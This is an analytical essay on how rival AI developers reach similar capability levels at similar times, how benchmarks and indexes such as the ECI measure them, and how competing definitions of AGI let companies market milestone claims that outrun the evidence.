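# Rival AI developers, near-simultaneous progress and the marketing of AGI claims

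## The developers, their buyers and the meaning of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it while selling their current systems, which are often about as good as their rivals'. AGI is therefore both a research goal and a selling point. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. To interpret that closing statement, a buyer needs to know a little about the market and more about what AGI means.

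### Who sells what, and to whom

A leading developer is a company whose best model sits at or near the highest measured capability. A model is a trained program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters, set during training. In December 2026 the three leading developers were OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT-6 models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, SpaceX's AI arm and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also compete, with somewhat less capable models.

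The cheapest product on sale is a monthly subscription. In November 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, advertised that $20 a month now buys access to a model that surpasses the best human intelligence in some domains; the blogger thezvi quotes him in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Software developers and businesses mostly pay for each token, a unit of text, that they send to or receive from a model. OpenAI also offers a version of its top model configured for lawyers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Governments buy AI through contracts for office work and defence.

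Some of these buyers can judge what they are buying much better than others. A subscriber can judge a model only from a handful of conversations. A law firm can test it on its own old cases, which gives much better evidence, but the results soon go out of date. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out on 3 September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. A ministry that signs a contract for several years is buying models it cannot test, because nobody has trained them yet.

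Most buyers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. Outside groups make some benchmarks, and AI companies make others. OpenAI built one from everyday errands such as meal planning and reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on it, up from 49.3% for its model of nine months earlier, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Companies also use such tests to train and tune their models, so a rising score partly reflects training for the test.

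Even results on an outside benchmark need careful reading. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI ran Astra one notch below its maximum reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at the maximum, where Fable is most expensive. It also reported that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had dropped nine in which a fallback model was used. These conditions don't make the figures false, but a buyer who saw only the headline would not know why thezvi, who follows these releases closely, calls the cost comparison comical.

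Testers also have to choose a harness, the software around a model that decides what it remembers and which tools it can use during a test. This choice can matter more than the choice of model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one benchmark under a plain harness and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compare crediting a model with gains from its tools to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They would still test the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use.

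An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A buyer with enough hardware can run it without paying the developer per token. This limits what the leading developers can charge for ordinary work and gives them a reason to emphasize what only their own models can do.

### Five definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in 1997 in an article on military technology, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. For years it stayed in technical papers, and its meaning has shifted since it spread beyond them, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Definitions now vary widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and kinds of task. By contrast, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*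 (2025) lists a definition under which an AI must beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Current disputes mostly involve five definitions that fall between these two.

OpenAI has the best-known definition of AGI. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because it is based on paid work, which economists already measure. But "most" could refer to hours worked, wages, occupations or the separate tasks within occupations, and AI could reach these thresholds years apart. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), also at Google DeepMind, raise two further problems in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. A test of economic value also seems to require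 that people actually deploy the system, so a machine able to do the work could fail because the law prohibited its use. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also had a cruder measure, $100 billion in profit. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), published a newer statement, *Our principles*. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing*, reads it as a sign that the company cares less about AGI than it did and more about getting its technology widely used.

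ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI without reference to money, as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A machine that already knew every trade would not qualify if it needed ten times as much practice as a person to learn a new one. The current benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, measures this efficiency by placing a system in unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions and counting its actions. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. The organisation said at the outset that a perfect score would not prove AGI, since the games are small and closed, unlike the world.

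The DeepMind framework by Morris and colleagues separates performance from generality, which people tend to conflate when they call a system "general". Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is how many tasks it can do that well, and is either narrow, covering a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

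| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, as of 2023 |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4 Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
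| 5 Superhuman | better than everyone | the protein-structure program AlphaFold | none |

The empty cells in "Levels of AGI" date from 2023, and a September 2025 revision left them empty. A "Competent AGI" has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and the DeepMind researchers think this level best matches most older definitions. They place OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at "Exceptional". So by DeepMind's reckoning, the two companies' standards for AGI differ as much as a median professional differs from one in the top 1%.

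They propose no test because, they say, nobody has settled which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. It is easier to show that a system is not AGI, since that takes only tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have objected that two degrees of breadth are too few and proposed five. Burnell and colleagues have since sketched a possible test that covers ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, with private tasks for each that are also given to people. But their 2026 proposal compares a system with a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, whereas the 2023 levels compare it with adults who have the skill. The newer standard is easier to meet wherever the skill is rare.

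Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went further and proposed a numerical score. *A Definition of AGI*, whose 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus, says an AGI must at least equal a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of mental skills. It uses a standard psychological theory of human abilities to split cognition into ten domains, each weighted 10%, and adapts the tests psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The scores for each domain are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from experience. Both models are old by now, so the scores are no guide to current systems, but the method still works. Hendrycks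 and colleagues stress that they measure human-level cognition and do not try to predict which jobs a machine could take over.

The last of the five began as a bet. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus at ten to one that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten things:

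1. Follow a new film, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain its characters and plot twist.
2. Do the same for a new novel, reading beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
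6. Produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Ordinary adults might be expected to manage the first four tasks, the next two need an expert, and the rest would challenge the best people alive. Ten separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring is allowed, within a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. A panel of judges decides the result. Both men agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that the "general" in AGI had been achieved. This is a little weaker than a definition, because it describes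 evidence of AGI without saying what AGI is.

### One system, five verdicts

Suppose a company sells a system that proves hard theorems and writes large programs better than nearly any professional. It does other desk work as well as a well-educated adult, provided it can finish in one sitting. But it has no lasting memory. In a job, it does very well for the first few days. By the second week it is repeating mistakes its manager has already corrected, and by the end of the month it has lost track of what it promised to whom.

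The system does not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People do most paid work in jobs that last for months, and a worker who needs supervision by the second week is not highly autonomous. The system does better if office work is counted as separate assignments of an hour or a day, as a sales department could argue it should be, but it still outperforms people only in mathematics and coding, which make up much less than half of the economy.

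This system also fails ARC Prize's definition of AGI, because people can learn to look after a client's account for a month and it cannot. It might still do very well on ARC-AGI-3, where each game is short and self-contained. The benchmark was built to approach the definition, but the two would then give opposite results, and only the benchmark produces a score that a developer could put in a press release.

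Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to describing the case. Give the system full marks in nine domains, which is generous, and a tenth of the marks in long-term memory storage. Its score is 91%. That is short of AGI, but it sounds very near, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn about exactly this: a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia". The cause is the ordinary average, which lets strength in one domain pay for failure in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces it with a family of averages. For domain scores x₁ to x₁₀, take

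M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give the weakest domain more weight. The invented system scores 91% at p = 1, 79% as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean), and 53% at p = −1 (the harmonic mean). The drop from 91% to 53% comes entirely from a decision about how far one ability can make up for another.

A vendor could also add a notebook, so that the system wrote down each day's events and reread them each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues count that sort of workaround as a "contortion" that hides the weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the product with everything built into it, so they would give credit for whatever the notebook achieved.

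On the DeepMind levels, the system rates as expert or better in the narrow column for mathematics and coding. In the general column it is at least "Emerging AGI", the level ChatGPT had reached by 2023. Whether it qualifies as "Competent AGI" depends on whether learning new skills is required, a question Morris and colleagues left open. The company could therefore market the system as AGI and cite a respected framework, and the claim would be true at the framework's lowest level of AGI.

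The system might pass the ten-task test, as none of the tasks involves holding a job. It should manage the film, the novel, the obituaries, the video game, the briefs, the code and the proofs, which makes seven. To pass, it would need an eighth, which has to be a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. If the judges accepted a major theorem as a "Nobel-caliber" discovery, the system would meet a standard that a leading sceptic of AI helped to write, even though it could not hold an office job for a month.

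*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) is a more formal version of this exercise. It tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels, psychological testing or learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The individual results deserve little weight, because Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. It is harder to dismiss the paper's conclusion about power, that whoever sets the working definition also determines when a company can say that AGI has arrived.

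Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term AGI has weakened in step with commercial incentives, with benchmark scores and shares of paid work displacing the older idea of flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. The timing fits only partly, because OpenAI wrote its economic definition in 2018, before it had a commercial product to promote. A simpler possibility is that sellers need not redefine AGI because they can leave it undefined. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined the statements that Brockman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made after the Astra launch and found that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

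### The argument in steps

The suspicion that rivalry itself leads developers to make AGI claims rests on four premises about the market, each open to doubt. The conclusion describes a tendency, so it could hold even if a company sometimes stays quiet.

1. Developers reach similar levels of ability at similar times. When several companies' best models score about the same at about the same time, the market is at parity, and a company cannot count on its product being visibly better than the next one.
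2. Buyers cannot easily judge quality for themselves. They go by benchmark scores, reputation and what the companies tell them.
3. The developer that buyers see as first gains from it, in customers, investment or staff. This gives each company a reason to make a milestone claim, a public statement that its system has reached a named level of ability, before a rival does.
4. Nobody can check a bare claim of AGI, since there is no agreed test. The claim is then close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that costs its speaker the same whether it is true or false. The premise is weaker for a company that names its definition: anyone can run the tests in *A Definition of AGI* and dispute the score.
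5. So milestone claims tend to outrun the evidence. The result is an overstated claim, one that leads its audience to expect more than the evidence supports, even if every figure in it is true. Buyers pay for, and rely on, abilities that are not there. Rivals who believe the claim, or fear that their own customers will, have a reason to hurry, and OpenAI's charter itself names the danger in that: a race that leaves no time for adequate safety precautions.

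## How close the leading developers are to each other

Parity between two AI developers can mean that their best models score equally on the same day, that they reached a given score within a few weeks of each other, or that their models are good at the same things, so a customer could swap one for the other without noticing. In 2026 the leading developers are close on scores and fairly close on dates, but their models' strengths differ much more.

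### Two ways to score a model

Most of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability that Epoch AI, a research organisation, works out from many benchmarks. By mid-2026 Epoch AI was combining 41 of them. The method is item response theory, which comes from the design of exams, and scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains it plainly. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope s, which measures how sharply scores rise around that point. A model with ability C should then score

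1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

A computer searches for the values of C, d and s that best fit all the recorded scores. Models need not all take the same tests, though Epoch AI wants at least four results for each model. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

The formula also shows why old benchmarks stop being useful. On a benchmark with d = 150 and s = 0.2, models with abilities of 150 and 155 would score 50% and 73%. Models at 170 and 175 are just as far apart but would score 98% and 99%, so the gap between them would almost vanish in a plain average of scores. Most benchmarks become this saturated within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The ECI is less affected because it gives more weight to benchmarks that still separate models, but its margin of error grows when few of those remain.

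Arena, a public website, rates models by human votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The ratings work much like chess ratings. The chance that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)). In March 2026 the best models of four companies were within 25 points of each other. By the formula, the highest-rated of the four would win only about 54 votes in 100 against the lowest.

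Votes measure what people like, which may differ from what a model can do. In July 2026, scaling01 reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, ranked first in Arena's web-page design ranking, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was about five points behind Fable. The two measures are hard to combine because the ECI requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out vote-based ratings.

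### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By July 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months, Epoch AI found.

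The seven-week figure makes the lead seem to change companies faster than it does, because a company can stay in first place for half a year with a series of models that each lead for only weeks. In Epoch AI's scores and release dates as of 1 September 2026, 17 models set a new record between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, and eight of them replaced a model from the same company. OpenAI held first place from April to November 2025 with four successive models, and from December 2025 to June 2026 with four more.

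Some changes of leader were also by tiny margins, as when Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 with 126.5 points to 126.2. Scores can also change later, because Epoch AI fits all of them together and each new result can shift the old ones. In the data behind Epoch AI's study of open-weight models, which ran to the end of May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 155.9, so Google led for two weeks that February. By September, Gemini's score had fallen to 154.6 and Codex's had risen to 156.2, which erased Google's lead from the record although neither company had changed its model.

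The record also omits models that companies haven't put on general sale. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161 (range 158 to 166), when Fable 5's was 160. Counting it would put Anthropic in front about two months before Fable 5 did. Anthropic's staff had used a version since 24 February, and other companies may also have had unreleased models, so outsiders can't say who was ahead that spring.

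Even a commercially available model may be hard to score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from answering some requests, which testers could either pass to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count as failures. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, about 8% of tasks went to Opus 4.8.

### What one point is worth in weeks

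A score gap is easier to understand as a length of time. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones, a delay Epoch AI estimated at four months. If 8 points correspond to four months, a one-point lead corresponds to about two weeks.

A reasonable estimate is two to four weeks per point. The low end uses Epoch AI's four-month delay between closed and open models, which counts an open model as level once the closed one is no longer significantly better. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the delay grew to six months, or about three weeks per point. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or one point every 26 days.

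Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap equal to 12 to 20 days of progress. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The margin of error is therefore about three points either way, or six to eleven weeks, which is several times the size of the lead. The two models took many of the same tests and probably share some of the error, so the overlap between the intervals slightly overstates the uncertainty about which model is ahead.

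OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro went on sale 47 days before Anthropic's Fable 5. Its score was about six weeks ahead of Epoch AI's trend line, which did not reach that level until early June. Fable 5's score was about two weeks ahead of the trend. That June, Anthropic could truthfully advertise the highest score, and OpenAI could truthfully say it had reached almost the same level seven weeks earlier.

### The companies behind

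The four-month delay for open-weight models is slightly longer than the three months that Epoch AI measured for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. The weaker results on private benchmarks are plausibly due to open-weight developers tuning their models harder for the public ones.

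In Epoch AI's comparison, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this average and the one for open-weight models describe much the same models. The two averages cover different periods and use different rules for what counts as catching up, so the three-month difference between them does not show that Chinese models are behind open-weight ones.

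A developer's lag can also be measured in two ways: backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, or forward, as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, scaling01 estimated its backward lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward lag behind Mythos Preview was almost nine months for the two Chinese developers he tracked most closely, though that is a forecast from trend lines and could easily be off by a few months.

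Kimi K3's lag also depended heavily on which index was used. It was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index. scaling01 points out that agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. The ECI also includes very hard mathematics, on which Kimi K3 did worse than an OpenAI model seven months older. Kimi K3's developer had published results on 35 benchmarks, none of which was a serious test of mathematics.

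Google's position shows that the leading group isn't fixed. In August 2026 its best model on the ECI, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1, fractionally below Kimi K3 and more than five points behind Fable 5. By the rates above, Google was about three to four and a half months behind Anthropic, roughly level with the best Chinese developer. Within three months it had the top model on the Intelligence Index. The indexes differ, so the jump may look bigger than it was, but a company's average lag is a poor guide to its position a quarter later.

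### Similar totals, different strengths

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra took the lead on Epoch AI's ECI with 166 points against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the two as equal. Epoch AI also calculates scores for separate fields, and these diverge much more. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a record 170 for Astra in mathematics. In software engineering, Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167.

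The ranking kept moving through the autumn. By 13 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. OpenAI answered with GPT-6.2 Astra four days later. Fable 5.2 kept first place, but only at its most expensive setting; one notch down, thezvi noted, everyone was tied at 62. On single tests the three companies were further apart, as the launch figures for Fable 5.2 in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* show:

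| Test | Anthropic | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 61.2% | 65.5% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 53.9% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 74.6%* | 64.8% | 68.1% |
| RoboDojo (controlling a simulated robot) | 64.9% | no figure | 29.8% |

*Mythos 5.2, the version Anthropic reserves for approved users. The other Anthropic figures are for Fable 5.2.

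Companies have most reason to choose flattering tests at a launch, and the OpenAI model in the table was about to be replaced. Even so, a buyer automating office paperwork and a buyer writing software would pick different suppliers based on the table. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at the end of November. The model came first on the paper's benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but did badly at software engineering.

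Models with similar ECI scores sometimes perform very differently on one kind of work. In the September data, Fable 5 was less than four points ahead of the standard GPT-5.5. On a test of professional coding tasks, Fable 5 solved 65.5% and GPT-5.5 solved 40.8%, each give or take about six points, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

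Companies at parity often still have a visible advantage to sell in a particular field. It is much harder for any of them to show that its model is better in general, which a company would have to show to support a claim about general intelligence.

### Who would be first to AGI

People define AGI differently, and the dates on which AI would meet the various definitions are probably much further apart than the companies are, so a lead of a few weeks doesn't settle who reached AGI first. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into separate abilities and compares each with human levels. Models have already passed every human group in scientific knowledge. In agentic work, which involves tasks with many steps, they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist around the summer of 2026. In fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems,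 the trend passes the best human groups in 2027 and 2028. Those dates are uncertain, because four of the ten runs of the statistical model gave a different answer that shifts them by anywhere from a few months to years. Even so, a definition based on knowledge and one based on fluid intelligence would date AGI more than a year apart.

Definitions of AGI that require sustained work or learning may take longer still to meet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly. In July, the models showed little sign of learning from experience. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

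Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B in everything. Under a loose definition, A reaches AGI in January 2027 and B in March 2027. Under a strict one, A reaches it in January 2028 and B in March 2028. If A uses the strict definition and B the loose one, B can announce AGI ten months before A, although it is behind on both. In general, if the definitions are D months apart and the companies are L months apart, the trailing company can announce D − L months earlier whenever D is larger than L. With L at a few weeks or months and D at a year or more, the choice of definition affects who announces first far more than the lead does.

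Developers' uneven strengths make it easier to market an AGI claim, because a company can choose a definition on which it leads. In September 2026, a definition that emphasized mathematics would have put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, and one that emphasized software engineering would have reversed the order.

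## Why several developers arrive at about the same time

Companies with similar money, chips and ideas might reach the same level separately, or one might get there first and the others copy it. The difference matters because a leader can do little about rivals who own the same chips, but it can try to make itself harder to copy. Both happen, but copying explains more of the progress of companies just behind the lead than of the leaders.

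### What a bigger budget buys

Training a large model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, known as compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI's lead over them was even larger. By this standard, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all rich in compute. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that the leading companies also rely on the same cloud providers, buy one another's services and invest in one another. A new generation of chips therefore probably reaches them at about the same time.

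To see how much an advantage in compute is worth, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, using the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

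where y is the score and c is the compute. The term δ depends only on the period in which the model came out, so it picks up methods that the whole field had learned by then. The term ν depends only on the developer and picks up a company's private methods, its "secret sauce". Whatever is left over, ε, belongs to the individual model.

The estimate of β is 0.79. A model that scores 50% would therefore score 69% with ten times the compute, but only 56% with twice the compute. A company can spend twice as much as a rival and lead by six points, a gap that looks like parity on many benchmarks.

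Compute mattered most among the best models. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two, and Mertens and colleagues calculate that this increase alone would account for the whole gain. Better methods also helped, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which cancelled out that benefit.

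Because of progress shared by the whole field, a company in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as a company in late 2024 to get the same score. The term δ, which measures this progress, rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, and dividing by β converts that rise into compute: 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5. This progress helps all developers, so it moves them forward together.

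The same conversion applied to ν puts the three leading developers within a factor of two of each other. OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as a group of small developers, Anthropic about 9 times and Google about 6 times, though the standard errors for OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly as large as the estimates themselves. The spread across all developers is up to 61-fold, but the most efficient companies were Nvidia and Microsoft, neither of which made the top-scoring models. Single models varied much more than the three leading developers did. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. A company that trains several models and sells the best can therefore make up for slightly worse methods.

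The study's weak points are its end date and its compute figures for the big commercial models, which come from an outside estimator. It also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data don't show how much compute this takes.

### Kaplan's figures

Anthropic's chief science officer has since described progress very differently. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress (better methods) has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The estimate for GPT-4.5 in the MIT data is 10^27.6, about 40 times that limit, yet these newer models easily beat it.

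Much of the disagreement comes from a change in how companies train. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives figures for three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same pretraining loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning raised o1's score more than a far bigger pretraining run raised GPT-4.5's.

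Mertens and colleagues excluded o1 and nine other reasoning models from their main analysis, so its result describes a period when better models were usually bigger. When they included those ten models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

Kaplan's claim also needs qualifying, because it covers only "most" Claude models and the exceptions may be the important ones. Vladimir Nesov pointed out, in a LessWrong thread that backslashN (2026) opened in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the wording is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

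If compute decides who leads, parity should last as long as budgets stay similar, but if methods decide it, only as long as methods spread from one company to the next.

### How methods spread

For years the companies published their best ideas. In 2017 Google researchers described the Transformer, the design underlying nearly all of today's leading models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and others published OpenAI research on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with compute. The three men later co-founded Anthropic.

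Companies publish less now, but partial information can be enough for others to build something similar. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months of its release, although the public details were limited. The big companies also get ideas from developers of open-weight models, who often publish their methods.

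Anthropic evidently expects rivals to benefit from any details of its research that become public. In 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how fast its research was going, and then removed much of the evidence from the public report. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

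Researchers change jobs often and take their methods with them. In the summer of 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Axios also mentions a lawsuit in which Apple accuses OpenAI of extracting confidential information from prospective hires.

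It is hard to say how much researchers changing jobs contributes to parity, since nobody can measure the knowledge they take with them. Epoch AI doubts that it helps poorer companies much, because researchers move to richer companies as well as away from them. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Among companies that can all pay top salaries, though, moves between them should tend to even out their knowledge.

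### Reasoning models and the question of independence

The best-documented case of copying followed OpenAI's release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Several other developers had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

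People often compare the near-simultaneous progress of AI developers to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first person to run one, in May 1954, and John Landy did it the following month. Once a rival has shown that something works, a company can invest heavily in it without worrying that the idea is a dead end.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. They see the same pattern in each era, in which a leading company jumps ahead and others work out what it did and reproduce it. Open models took until July 2024 to catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from early 2023. They needed about 8.5 months to close the gap that o1-preview opened, and 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

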